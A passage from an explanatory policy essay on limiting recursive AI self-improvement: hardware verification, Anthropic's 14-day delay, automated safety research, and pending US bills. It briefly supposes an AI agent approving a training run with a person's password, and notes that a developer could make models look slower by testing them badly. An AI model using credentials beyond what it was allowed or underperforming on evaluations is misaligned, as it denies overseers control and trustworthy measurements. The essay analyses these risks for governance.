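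Hardware verification is more promising for a cap on computing power, or a compulsory wait between models, than for a rule about human approval. A record from a chip could show when a large training run started, but not whether a person had approved it or only an AI agent using that person's password. Governments would also have to agree on the equipment and install it in enough data centres, and a country that suspected that the devices were being used for spying would refuse them.

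Until then, the objection is a strong one. A company that stops alone can still limit what it loses by accepting a short, fixed delay, as Anthropic has. It loses much less from a two-week delay per model than from an open-ended pause, but the shorter delay also provides much less safety.

### Losing automated safety research

AI agents that improve a model's abilities can also work on making it safer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that AI systems have autonomously produced better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did. A broad ban on automated AI research would stop this safety work too. If a company then developed more capable models by slower, human-led methods, its safety research might fall further behind.

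Drafters could address this by limiting what the agents work on. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to capabilities research, so its safety teams could presumably use a new model immediately. If other companies did the same, safety researchers would get a two-week head start with each new model, which is better than a rule that slows both kinds of work equally.

The same project can serve both purposes. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company that classified its own projects would be tempted to call much of its work safety research. It would be more practical for an inspector to check whether the developer used the result to train a more capable successor. If so, the project would count towards the limit, whatever the company called it. This rule would restrict some real safety work, but agents could still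 test models, search for dangerous behaviour and build better monitors.

### Bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several binding rules that would affect RSI, but none had become law by early December 2026. The mildest, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to monitor how AI systems autonomously research and develop later models. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill is a direct response to the July statement. It would not stop any of the five cases, but it could provide the measurements legislators would need to set a limit.

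Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that was only seven weeks old. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares Trahan's revised version with two other proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how closely they address self-improvement:

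- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it contains no general limit on RSI.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A company could go through many rounds of self-improvement internally before it had anything to release.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

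The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the Statement on RSI asks for. Evaluators inside a company could monitor models that it never releases, and the limits would apply whether or not the company agreed to them. The bill would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, which would give companies a financial reason to keep control of their agents even if a regulator has not noticed a problem.

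A speed limit also avoids some of the arguments over definitions. Anthropic's threshold requires somebody to judge whether AI plausibly caused the acceleration, while a general limit on capability growth would apply whatever the cause. It would cover growth that came from a self-improvement loop people could stop, from talented human researchers, or from buying ten times as many chips. Some developers will think this unfair, since it would restrict progress that nobody would call self-improvement.

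Measuring the speed would still be difficult. METR's estimates for a single company range from barely faster to about three times as fast, and a company near the limit could make itself look slower by testing its models badly. A regulator might do better to limit things it can count, such as the computing power used in a training run or the number of days between models.

The most drastic bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, would not measure speed. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would cover even AI-written code intended for developing an advanced model. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could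 easily modify to do so. A court could plausibly apply that definition to models already on sale, so the ban might reach much further than its title suggests.

All of these bills would have an advantage over the declarations, because American developers could not opt out of them. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, which means June 2028 even if Congress acted at once. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring about as much progress as three years did at the old rate. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. If that is even roughly right, companies could be running the stoppable loop before the government had any power to slow it down.
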